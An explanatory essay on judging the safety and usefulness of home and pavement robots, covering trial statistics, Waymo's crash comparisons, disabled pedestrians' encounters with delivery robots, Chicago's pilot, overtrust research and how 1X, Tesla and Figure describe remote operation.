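Figure's executives stressed that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, as 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports. This rules out a correlation of 1 between outcomes in the same home, since some homes would then have had no successes, but success rates could still differ greatly between homes. In a home where the robot succeeds only one time in five, it still has a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts.

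A company that can run 420 trials would learn more about homes in general from three trials in each of 140 homes than from 14 in each of 30. If results from the same home have a correlation of 0.3, the trials in 140 homes would give about as much information as 260 independent trials, compared with 86 for the trials in 30 homes. Recruiting and visiting 140 homes costs more, which is probably why companies rarely do it.

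### What a trial without injuries can rule out

A trial in which nobody is hurt puts an upper limit on the plausible injury rate, but the true rate is probably not zero.

Let λ be the true rate of harmful events per hour and *T* the exposure in hours. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λT). The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

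e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

This is the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above 3/T, more than 95% of such trials would have at least one harmful event.

A trial in 100 homes, with the robot running four hours a day for 90 days, gives 36,000 hours of exposure, so the upper bound is one harmful event in 12,000 hours. At that rate, one household would have a harmful event about once in more than eight years of use, but 10,000 households would use the robot for 14.6 million hours a year, and about 1,200 people would be hurt annually. The true number might be far lower, or zero, and the trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The shorter protocol for a tidying robot, with 2,400 one-hour sessions, could rule out only rates above one in 800 hours.

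The bound applies only to the people and conditions in the trial. If a child was in the room for 2% of the 36,000 hours, that is 720 hours, and the bound for injuries to children is one per 240 hours with a child present.

Dangers that come from the building need a separate calculation, based on the number of homes instead of the hours of operation. If a tea-carrying robot tips its mug beside stair gates, more hours in homes without them would never reveal the problem. If none of the 100 homes in a trial has a stair gate, the trial can show with 95% confidence only that at most about 3% of homes have one. Among 10,000 customers, that could still be about 300 homes.

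Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars had a rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because the estimate would have to be based on nearly a hundred deaths.

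*Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale, and that developers needed other methods as well. More common harms take fewer miles to test. By the same rule, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate was no higher than the human rate used in the paper. The same reasoning applies to home robots, but their makers have no human rate to compare against.

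### Interventions, chosen homes and changing software

The rule of three is based on harm that happened. In a supervised trial, the attendant is there to prevent harm, so a record without harm shows how safe the robot and the attendant are together. That record no longer applies if the company removes the attendant.

To estimate what the robot would have done alone, the team has to log each intervention and replay it without the person's action. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving in and around Phoenix, mostly with a trained driver at the wheel. When a driver had taken over, Waymo's engineers simulated what would have happened if the car had carried on. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and another 29 occurred only in simulation, so counting only the actual contacts would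 have missed more than half of the total.

The same method could change the conclusion of the 36,000-hour home trial. Suppose nobody was hurt but attendants intervened 120 times, and reviewers judge that six of those events would have ended in an injury without the intervention. The estimated rate for an unsupervised robot is then one injury per 6,000 hours, with a 95% interval from about one in 16,000 to one in 2,800. This estimate is twice the upper bound the team would have reported if it had ignored the interventions.

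Scenes from a home are harder to replay in simulation than scenes from a road, because the simulator would need to predict how a duvet folds or which way a startled person steps. Reviewers can instead examine the video and the movements the learned policy had planned, without knowing whether their judgment will delay the launch. They will sometimes disagree, so the team should report how often. A drop from ten interventions a week to two is also ambiguous, because the robot may have improved or the attendants may have relaxed.

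The choice of homes can bias a result even if the team counts everything correctly. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had rented the 30 homes, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. 爱范儿 points out that rented homes have varied layouts but may lack everyday mess, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable between the sofa cushions. In the tidying video, staff scattered the objects and a person handed the robot its basket. Unlike a family, staff may know which messes are hard for the robot to tidy.

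Volunteers can bias a trial's results because they may have more space, more patience and more interest in machines than later customers. They may also clear the floor before a session or keep the dog in the garden. By reweighting its results, the team can correct for differences it has measured, but not for those it hasn't recorded, such as how careful the volunteers were. For example, if a fifth of trial homes have pets but half of customers' homes do, the team can give more weight to the results from homes with pets.

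Software updates are a problem because they split the exposure between versions. If the company changes the learned policy halfway through the 36,000 hours, the new version has only 18,000 hours of exposure, and its bound is one in 6,000. The team may count the earlier hours too if it can show that the change did not affect safety, but this is difficult for a retrained policy. Freezing the software avoids the problem during a pilot but is impractical over years of commercial service, so long-running totals nearly always mix versions.

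### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo is one of the few companies that have driven enough miles to compare their injury crash rate directly with that of human drivers. Its rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the 271.3 million driverless miles that El Español reported, those rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,020 for human drivers.

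Chance could account for only a small part of that difference. With 182 crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.57 to 0.77 per million miles, or 80% to 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. These ranges assume that the crashes are independent and that the benchmark is exact.

Outsiders have checked parts of the comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version written by Waymo employees, was published in a peer-reviewed journal and found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people from the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two claims for bodily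 injury where human drivers would have had about 26. Companies must also report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, so others can examine the crash count, but the mileage comes from Waymo.

Most of the dispute is about the human benchmark. Police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas a robotaxi records nearly every contact. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human injury rate, using a government estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the 3.77 benchmark includes that correction, removing it would lower the benchmark to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The robotaxis would still have a lower injury rate, but the size of the difference depends partly on an estimate of unreported crashes.

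In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Koopman (2022), an engineer who studies driverless cars, questions using the average driver as the benchmark. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so a driverless car could be safer than average but less safe than a sober driver in a new car. He also argues that total harm could fall even as harm shifts onto pedestrians or other vulnerable people. Waymo's results by crash type partly address this concern, at least for pedestrians. On the first objection, Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with recent car models and still found about 90% fewer injury claims, though this comparison still included drunk drivers.

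Waymo's cars may well be involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, but deaths are too rare for mileage alone to have established this yet. Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly match the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the crash still counts in this comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes that a driver did nothing to cause. One fatal crash raises the upper bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T. Even if this had been the only one, the bound would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above RAND's human figure of 1.09.

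An injury rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. The three Waymo cars that entered a freeway construction zone in November 2026 would have raised the rate only if someone was injured.

### Why household robots have no benchmark

Waymo can make its comparison because people already drive in the same cities, police record many of their crashes, and governments estimate how far they travel. A maker of tidying robots has no equivalent data. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission collects emergency department data on injuries linked to household products, but nobody counts the hours people spend picking up toys, so an injury rate cannot be calculated. Most spills, bruises and trips also never lead to a hospital visit.

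It is also unclear what the robot should be compared with. A robotaxi mostly replaces journeys that a person would have driven, but a tidying robot might replace a parent, a paid cleaner or nobody. If nobody would have tidied, the toys would have stayed on the floor, where someone could trip over them. Some harms are also new, such as a humanoid falling on a child. A parent putting toys away is unlikely to fall on a child with that much weight, so the human rate for that accident is close to zero and is not a useful target.

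A company could build its own small benchmark by recording falls, spills and minor injuries in the trial homes for a month before the robot arrives. Recording for four hours a day in 100 homes would give 12,000 hours, which would probably be enough to detect a large change in spills. But if serious injuries happened once in 100,000 hours, the company would most likely record none in that month, and would have nothing to compare with the robot's own record of no serious injuries.

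## Getting feedback from the full range of people a robot meets

A trial counts only what the robot records or an attendant notices, and both can miss harm to people nearby. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a four-lane street in her power wheelchair when she found a delivery robot standing in the dropped kerb on the far side. The robot's maker, Starship Technologies, was testing about 25 of them around the campus. According to Ackerman's account on the website of NCDJ, a disability journalism centre, the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She got out of the road by forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. Girma (2020), a disability-rights lawyer who also met a robot that stayed in her way, quotes Ackerman on the "painful jolt" and the risk of getting stuck halfway.

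Starship reviewed its footage and told The Spoon that Ackerman "was able to access passage onto the sidewalk". That statement is true but incomplete, and someone who had only the footage would probably have logged the encounter as harmless.

### What each group can report

People who meet a robot in different roles notice different problems, and many of these problems leave no trace in the robot's logs.

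| Who | What they can report |
|---|---|
| Buyers | What they expected from the advertising, and whether the robot is worth its price |
| Daily users | The work they do to help it, such as clearing the floor first, which the log records as the robot's success |
| People cared for | Whether its help feels frightening or humiliating, and whether they feel able to refuse it |
| Co-workers | The extra jobs it creates, such as answering its alerts or freeing it from a doorway |
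| Visitors | What they thought it was about to do, when nobody had explained it to them |
| Passers-by | Detours, waits and scares, including those of people who now avoid the street altogether |

These roles often conflict. A daughter may buy a robot for her father, who dislikes it, while his paid carer has to charge it. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Askari and colleagues, 2025) therefore recruited people in groups of three: an older person, a relative or friend who helped them, and a professional carer. Carers used an app to set reminders about meals and medicine, and a small table-top robot spoke them aloud to the older person. Interviewing only the carers would have left out the people who had to listen to the reminders.

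### Why the first volunteers are a poor sample

Early adopters, the people who buy or volunteer first, differ from later customers, and people who finish a trial may differ from those who drop out. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robot that helps children talk about school, illustrates both problems. The study began with 14 families and included interviews, joint design of activities, and a week with the robot at home. Ten families finished. Only one of the other four gave a reason, saying it did not need the extra support.

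The ten families found the robot helpful for sharing news about school and for getting children ready in the morning. But all ten had helped to design it, and most of the households in the study earned at least $100,000 a year. Four other families had left the study. If eight of the ten had said they would keep the robot, that would have been 80% of the families who finished. It would have been only 57% of those who started if the four who left would have said no. The sample was reasonable for exploring what such a robot might do, which was the study's aim, but it would be a poor basis for predicting sales or problems in other homes.

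Random recruitment doesn't solve this in a small trial. If 5% of future customers use a wheelchair, a random sample of 20 homes has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A team should instead set a minimum number of places for each group that might have a different experience:

- **Age and disability.** The trial needs people over 80, and people with limited movement, sight, hearing or memory. Registries can help to find them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of how fast and how close an assistive robot should move, found its ten participants through a physical disability registry. People on a registry have already agreed to hear from researchers, so the team should also ask clinics and disabled people's organisations.
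- **Language.** If the robot takes spoken instructions, the trial needs people with different accents and first languages. An independent interpreter is better than a son or daughter, who may soften a complaint.
- **Household type.** Someone living alone has nobody to free a stuck robot, and in a shared flat one person may want it while three do not.
- **Attitude.** The team can ask applicants whether they would have such a robot at home without payment, and keep a third of the places for those who say no or are unsure. It should also ask people who decline the trial for their reason.

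With only a few people in each group, the team can discover a problem but can't measure how common it is.

### What each method misses

Watching people use a robot reveals habits they no longer notice, such as lifting a rug before the robot passes. Families tidy up for an observer, though, and an observer can't stay for months. People can keep diaries between visits, but they tend to stop when they lose interest in the robot, which is when the team most needs to know what happened.

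Interviews can uncover the reasons behind a habit, but the answers can depend on who else is in the room. Xu and colleagues held their first interviews with whole families, and the children often ran around and joined in for a few minutes at a time. Parents gave most of the answers, so the findings from that stage lean towards their view. A care-home resident may be reluctant to criticise a robot in front of the nurse who brought it. Questionnaires are cheap and easy to compare, but *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots*, a review of how researchers measure acceptance, concludes that they are not enough by themselves and recommends combining them with interviews, observation and records of actual use.

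People who never joined the trial can give feedback through a complaint channel if they know it exists and who operates the robot they met. Chicago's first delivery robots arrived in late 2024, but the city did not add a category for them to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints, until December 2025, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Few complaints in the first year would therefore have been weak evidence that people were content. Even after the category was added, the number of complaints is hard to interpret without knowing how many trips or miles the robots travelled.

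Complaining in public can also draw abuse. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that Mark Chaney, a disability advocate in California, received hateful attacks as well as support after he posted a video of his collision with a delivery robot in 2025. Some people will therefore give feedback only through a private channel.

Community meetings let residents question a company directly and hear one another's concerns. But they favour people with a free evening and strong opinions, and someone who has stopped using a pavement because of the robots may not be able to get to the meeting.

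### The novelty effect

People often use a device a great deal at first because it is new. This *novelty effect* can make the results of a short trial very misleading. Suppose a family uses a robot ten times in the first week, then 30% less each week than the week before. By the eighth week it uses the robot less than once. Projecting the first week's use over all eight weeks would give 80 uses, but the true total would be about 31.

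*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) is the best-known long study of robots in homes and is almost ten years old. The researchers put 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked those who refused or abandoned them why. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and useful to keep them later. A demonstration or a one-week trial mostly tests whether the robot is enjoyable and easy to use.

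The same researchers questioned the households at six points, and *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports that ratings of the robot fell at first and later rose. The researchers attribute the rise to the *mere-exposure effect*, in which people come to like things as they grow familiar. Dropouts can produce a similar rise. If 35 households rate a robot 8 out of 10 and 35 rate it 4, the average is 6. If 20 of the unhappy households stop answering, the average rises to 6.8 although nobody has changed their mind. A trial should therefore keep interviewing people who have stopped using the robot.

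These were social robots, built for company and conversation. A robot that folds laundry might hold people's interest longer because it does a job. But people may also watch it less closely as the novelty fades, which matters more for a heavy robot with an arm than for a talking robot on a table.

Several newer studies have lasted weeks or months. Hofstede and colleagues interviewed 90 participants in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands at the beginning, middle and end of trials lasting two to six weeks. People most wanted the robot to adapt to them personally and to interact more, which is unsurprising, since it could speak but not respond to speech. Connectedness and dignity also came up in the interviews, though the team had not set out to study them. The team recruited participants through the care networks of the project's partners, so it probably missed people with little contact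 with care services. The fieldwork dates from 2022, before conversational robots improved.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) studied how blind participants used a guiding robot in three sessions over three weeks. Most tests of navigation aids last only a few hours. The paper also notes that novelty can return when a device changes, so a team that updates its robot during a trial should not treat enthusiasm soon afterward as settled opinion.

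Even lasting use does not prove that a robot helps. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) tested this with autistic children who already had a social robot called Qrobot at home. Researchers randomly assigned families to carry on as usual or to put the robot out of sight for eight weeks, and assessed the children before and after. In the group that kept it, 16 of 19 families reported using it daily or almost daily. As its title indicates, the study distinguishes that enthusiasm from any benefit that carries over into the rest of a child's life. Makers of home robots could run a similar test by taking the robot back for a month to see what the household misses.

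Some problems take even longer to appear. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis lived with a talking robot for 18 months. When the team replaced one person's robot with an identical-looking unit, a swap an engineer would consider routine, its count of days since first activation restarted, which confused the owner. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) adds that long deployments expose unreliable parts, maintenance work and the burden of alerts on staff, and advises teams to log every missed docking and lost connection from the first day.

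There is still little evidence that care robots improve people's health. A systematic review, *Effectiveness and usability of care robots in supporting older adults*, searched for work on frail older people from January 2000 to April 2025 and included only nine studies, five of which examined physical frailty.

### A robot adjusted with its user

Disabled people can also shape a robot before anyone evaluates it. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes how researchers working on the feeding robot FEAST first studied the needs of 21 disabled people, then tried the system at home for five days with two community researchers.

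*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-day study in the home of a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. When he tried to move his hands, the sleeves picked up faint muscle signals, and software turned these into commands for a wheeled robot with one arm.

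For the first five days, the team trained the software on his signals and adapted the controls. They assigned fewer gestures to his right hand because the software recognised that hand's gestures less reliably. They then left the design unchanged for seven days of evaluation. Over the deployment he did 11 kinds of task, including drinking, opening doors, wiping surfaces and positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium, which researchers would probably not have thought to test in a laboratory.

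Separating the two phases was good practice, because a design that changes every day produces no stable results. But the evidence comes from one man with researchers at hand, and the gesture software typically needed retraining twice a day. He also steered the robot himself, with some automatic help, so the trial is better evidence about the controls than about how a learned policy would behave in his home.

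### From a blocked ramp to a testable requirement

The University of Pittsburgh paused Starship's tests within two hours of Ackerman's first post about the incident. Starship apologised and said that its robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp, but that its map of that junction contained an error, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship corrected the map and began checking other junctions. The robots returned that Friday under human supervision, on routes changed to leave more space at crossings, as Martines reports in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*. The service was fully running by January 2020.

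Correcting one map fixes the problem at only one corner. To prevent it elsewhere, a team would need a requirement that the robot can clearly fail, such as *at every crossing on an approved route, a waiting robot keeps its whole body at least 1.2 metres from the kerb ramp and from the path leading to it*. A second requirement could cover breakdowns: *if a robot stops in a kerb ramp, a remote operator moves it before the next walk signal*. Alisa Grishman, another wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, described being stuck behind a robot in a kerb ramp for three changes of the lights.

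Robot logs are a poor way to check the first requirement because, if the map puts the ramp in the wrong place, the log will still show the robot waiting correctly. Someone has to take measurements at the corner, and wheelchair users should take part because they will notice if 1.2 metres leaves no room to turn. The team should visit every corner, since a mapping error causes the same failure each time a robot waits there. If the team watches 300 waits and sees no violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate, assuming the waits are independent. For 25 robots that each wait at 40 crossings a day, a 1% rate would mean ten blocked ramps daily, so the team would need more observations before claiming that the problem was rare.

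Ackerman doubted that the robot could wait anywhere without causing this kind of problem. She may be right about some corners. A crossing that cannot meet the requirement should fall outside the robot's operating limits, even if the detour slows deliveries.

This requirement would not have helped Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, because the robot he met was moving. On 12 September 2025 he was riding his mobility scooter along a pavement in West Hollywood, California. ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) reports his claim that a Serve Robotics robot kept blocking him, cut in front when he passed it, stopped, causing him to hit it, and then backed into him. Serve said that the robot had tried to give way and then come to a full stop. Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, which summarises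 other outlets' coverage, reports that Serve denied the robot had reversed but accepted that it had misjudged what Chaney was about to do.

Stopping is usually the cautious choice when a robot can't predict a person's movements, but it is less safe for someone close behind on a scooter. A test for this would have scooter users repeatedly overtake the robot on a narrow pavement, and would count how often it changed course or stopped within their braking distance.

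Serve also promised technical improvements and an Accessibility Council of disabled people. A council could help if it sees the test results and can delay a release, but the promise doesn't guarantee either. Fortune (2026) reports that Serve's rival Coco sends data about obstacles on the pavement to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The data may help blind people avoid a fallen scooter, but sharing it doesn't make Coco's own robots easier to get past.

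### Chicago's pilot and the power to stop it

Chicago's city council approved a pilot of pavement delivery robots in 2022. The city's transport department said it would assess whether the robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. The permit requires companies to report injuries, but injury reports would not cover a blocked ramp or a frightened pedestrian, so the city could not tell from them whether the robots were inconveniencing people.

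In late 2025, more than 800 residents signed a petition to pause the pilot. They wanted the city to publish its findings on safety and disability access, discuss them at a public hearing and set clear rules, Robotics & Automation News reports. By February 2026, the petition had about 3,500 signatures. That month, 1st Ward council member Daniel La Spata held an online meeting and surveyed residents about letting the robots cover the whole ward. He received more than 750 responses, nearly 84% of them strongly opposed, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*. He refused the expansion, and Coco stayed in the part of the ward it already served.

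An open survey overrepresents annoyed people, just as a volunteer trial overrepresents enthusiasts. Chicago's wards average about 55,000 people, so roughly 1.4% responded. The survey shows that hundreds of residents objected strongly, but it doesn't reliably estimate opinion in the ward. A random sample of addresses, with extra effort to reach disabled residents, would have been better evidence for either side.

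Critics object that consultation makes a trial look as if residents consented to it, while leaving them unable to change or stop it. Events in Pittsburgh partly support this objection. *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* (Martines, 2019) reports that the city required Starship to meet an accessibility programme and a neighbourhood organisation before it would issue a permit. The organisation hosted a public meeting in August, but its director said afterwards that "we don't have any responsibility for those robots". Ackerman was stuck in the road two months later. When testing resumed, the university told people to send feedback to Starship, which had not answered Martines's question about how many complaints it had received.

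Chicago's record also partly supports the objection. Robots were already running in the ward before the meeting and survey, and they stayed there afterwards. Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports that a Serve representative told the news site Block Club that robot delivery was "an option for the consumer". Pedestrians can't opt out the way customers can in the app. A Coco robot shattered a second bus shelter within a week of Serve's crash in March 2026. Serve still expanded to the South Side, and it plans to add five more neighbourhoods in 2027.

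But consultation sometimes has an effect. The university stopped Starship's tests the same day, and La Spata's refusal kept robots out of most of his ward. In both cases people complained to someone who could say no and who chose to listen. Residents elsewhere could not count on the same response.

Giving every group of objectors a veto would also be unfair to people who want the service, including some who find it hard to leave home. A city can instead announce before the trial which findings would pause it, who will decide, and how soon that person must publicly answer a complaint. It can give disabled pedestrians a formal part in the decision, since they bear much of the risk. A care home can do the same for its residents before signing a contract for a robot.

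Chicago already has one strong safeguard, because the pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council votes to continue it. Residents therefore do not have to win a vote to stop the robots. The value of the consultation will depend largely on whether the council has the complaint figures and the findings on disability access when it votes.

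## Telling people what the robot can and cannot do

People's beliefs about what a robot can do affect whether a parent leaves it running while the children play, or whether a resident wants it off the pavement. Developers shape these beliefs through advertisements, demonstrations, manuals and warning lights. They should aim for *calibrated trust*, where people rely on a robot about as much as its performance justifies. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) calls relying on it too much "overtrust" and relying on it too little "undertrust". Someone who overtrusts a tidying robot lets it clear a floor with tablets on it, while someone who undertrusts it follows it round the room and saves little effort by using it.

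How much people should trust a robot depends on how bad a failure would be as well as on how often it fails. If a robot misfolds four towels in ten and refolding one takes a minute, an owner who leaves it alone spends an average of 24 seconds per towel on refolding, which is less time than watching the robot would take. If the same robot leaves the front door unlocked one night in a hundred, the owner should check the door every night. A general impression that the robot is "good" or "bad" doesn't help much with either decision.

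### People who followed a robot they had seen fail

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a simulated fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant through a building in a non-emergency task, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including the 13 it had guided badly.

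All 13 people followed the robot after seeing it fail. The group was small, but if fewer than 79% of such people would follow the robot, the chance of all 13 doing so would be under 5%. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The experiment shows less about why people followed the robot. Participants in a university building may have trusted the university not to endanger them, or guessed that the smoke was fake. As many might have followed a plain arrow on the wall. People in an emergency have little time to think, while a family with a tidying robot may see it fail every day for months. The result therefore applies best to short, stressful encounters with an unfamiliar robot, and much less to everyday use at home.

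Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, suggested afterwards that the more important question might be how to stop people from trusting rescue robots too much (World Economic Forum, *Would you trust a robot to save your life?*, 2016). In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), he still reported that people tend to rely on robots when they should not.

### Explanations and stated confidence

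The newer experiments give only partial support to the obvious remedy, which is to have the robot explain its actions or state how sure it is. Some suggest this could backfire.

Hunt (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a computer firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them straight away. Trust fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but trust recovered better when the robot had given one. This recovery is useful if the robot was right to decline, but the study tested how to repair trust, and a convincing reason might also repair trust in a robot that had made a mistake.

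*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with an assistive robot's explanations also trusted it more, for all three kinds of explanation studied. This correlation doesn't show that satisfaction causes trust, since people who like a robot may rate it highly on everything. But if pleasing explanations do raise trust, they will also raise it for an unreliable robot.

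The most encouraging result comes from a study without robots. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) looked at people answering questions together with an AI system and deciding when to hand over to it. The system's stated confidence did not strongly predict when they switched, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. For a tidying robot, the equivalent might be a message that a blanket is hiding part of the floor, which the owner can check, instead of a message that the floor is 80% likely to be clear. It is not yet known whether this would work in a home, with a tired owner and a robot that sends such messages all day.

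### What 1X tells NEO's buyers

NEO, the home humanoid from 1X, is a good test of how makers describe their robots, because the company took orders from the public long before it had robots to deliver. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), calls NEO "consumer-ready" and the most capable humanoid on earth. The tasks it lists for the first day are much more modest: opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night.

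The announcement includes folding laundry among the jobs NEO takes on at the click of a button. The product page, 1X's *NEO*, uses "Laundry" as the example for Expert Mode, in which an employee helps with complex tasks that the robot doesn't know. A buyer who read only the announcement could reasonably expect the robot to fold shirts by itself, while the product page suggests that a person in a headset would fold them.

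The product page also describes the expert as someone who can "remotely supervise" the robot, which suggests that the robot is doing the work. SMARTmania reports that in the early press test the operator steered every movement, including two minutes spent folding one piece of clothing, which is teleoperation. 1X made no secret of the operator and sells the service openly, so a critic quoted by InsideEVs went too far in calling NEO a "deception" because a person had controlled every chore in the demonstration. But because a person did everything, the test provides no evidence that NEO can do the tasks it is supposed to do alone.

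1X has promised several controls over these sessions:

- **Permission.** The owner schedules each session and then lets the expert in by voice or phone. The experts are 1X employees in the United States.
- **A light.** Rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while an expert is connected. They turn blue, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.
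- **Blurring.** Software blurs the people in the expert's view, though not the letters on the table.
- **No-go areas.** The owner can close off rooms such as the bathroom. NEO then never enters them, so it can't clean them either.
- **Blocked tasks.** Besides cooking, NEO does not pick up anything too heavy, hot or sharp, as Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports.

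The light is the only one of these meant for everyone in the room, but only people who know what the colours mean can understand it. According to the product page, the same rings also show the battery level and whether the robot is paying attention. A babysitter who sees blue ears may think the robot is charging. The owner can also steer NEO from anywhere in the world, so the person looking through its cameras may be the babysitter's employer. A short spoken announcement at the start of every remote session would be much clearer than a colour.

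A guest who has seen NEO carry a mug in the demonstration videos may well hand it a full mug of hot tea, despite the block on hot objects. The guest needs to know about the limit at that moment, but has probably never opened the owner's app.

### Data from the home and promises on paper

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 supply data from their homes so that 1X can improve the robot. SMARTmania reports that owners can refuse and still use the robot. If they do refuse, NEO still sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers while it works, though 1X says it does not store the data there.

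1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers website visits, purchases and job applications, but does not include these rules or mention the robot's cameras or microphones. Boston Dynamics' *Privacy Policy*, by comparison, links to separate notices for its Spot and Stretch robots.

Who looks at the recordings also matters. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes to train its software. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures, and some, including one of a woman on the toilet, ended up in private groups on social media. The testers had agreed to the data collection but not to having their pictures shared this way, and a consent form that mentioned only "images to improve the product" would not have prepared them for it.

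1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) further weaken what the company has told buyers by describing specifications and performance data as only a "general illustration", not a warranty that any robot will match them. Such clauses are common, and the final terms of sale may promise more. But the published specifications list NEO's weight, lifting strength and walking speed and give no success rate for any chore, so even if they were binding, a buyer could not learn from them how reliably NEO folds shirts.

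The company's later claims have the same gap. In January 2026, 1X introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and then turns it into movements. It announced that NEO could now act "across countless scenarios". SMARTmania's account is more useful to a buyer because it reports that the robot still had trouble with pouring and drawing, and needed twelve seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement.

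Customers have not yet been able to check any of this. In April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) told people who had ordered that some would get their robots in 2026 and others later. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* still gave the end of 2026 as the date of the first private deliveries. No public report confirms that any customer had a NEO by December 2026.

### Tesla's party and Figure's work at BMW

At an event in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids poured drinks and chatted with guests. People remotely controlled part of what the robots did, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, did not mention this on stage, according to SMARTmania. Guests could not tell which movements or jokes came from a person, so many probably overestimated what the software could do.

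Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, cut open its humanoid IRON on stage to prove to suspicious audiences that nobody was inside, according to Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* (2026). This ruled out a person in a costume, but not a remote operator. The Swiss firm Embodied AI is more direct about how its factory humanoid, AIR, relies on human operators. It says that an operator controls the robot at the start of every job, that the software typically takes over within a month, and that the operator then stays available for anything new.

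In April 2025 Fortune reported that Brett Adcock, chief executive of the robotics company Figure, had spoken of a fleet of robots doing end-to-end work at BMW's South Carolina plant. BMW told the magazine that one robot at a time was working there, on a single task. Adcock called the article false and threatened to sue for defamation.

The pilot's published total of about 1,250 operating hours fits BMW's description better. Ten robots working ten-hour shifts would have reached that total in two and a half weeks, but the pilot lasted ten months. Figure may have rotated several robots at the plant, which would make "fleet" true in a sense. "Contributed to 30,000 cars" is also true, but it does not specify the size of the contribution. Readers could have judged for themselves if Figure had written from the start that one robot at a time placed three metal parts per car on a welding fixture.

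### A specimen statement for a home robot

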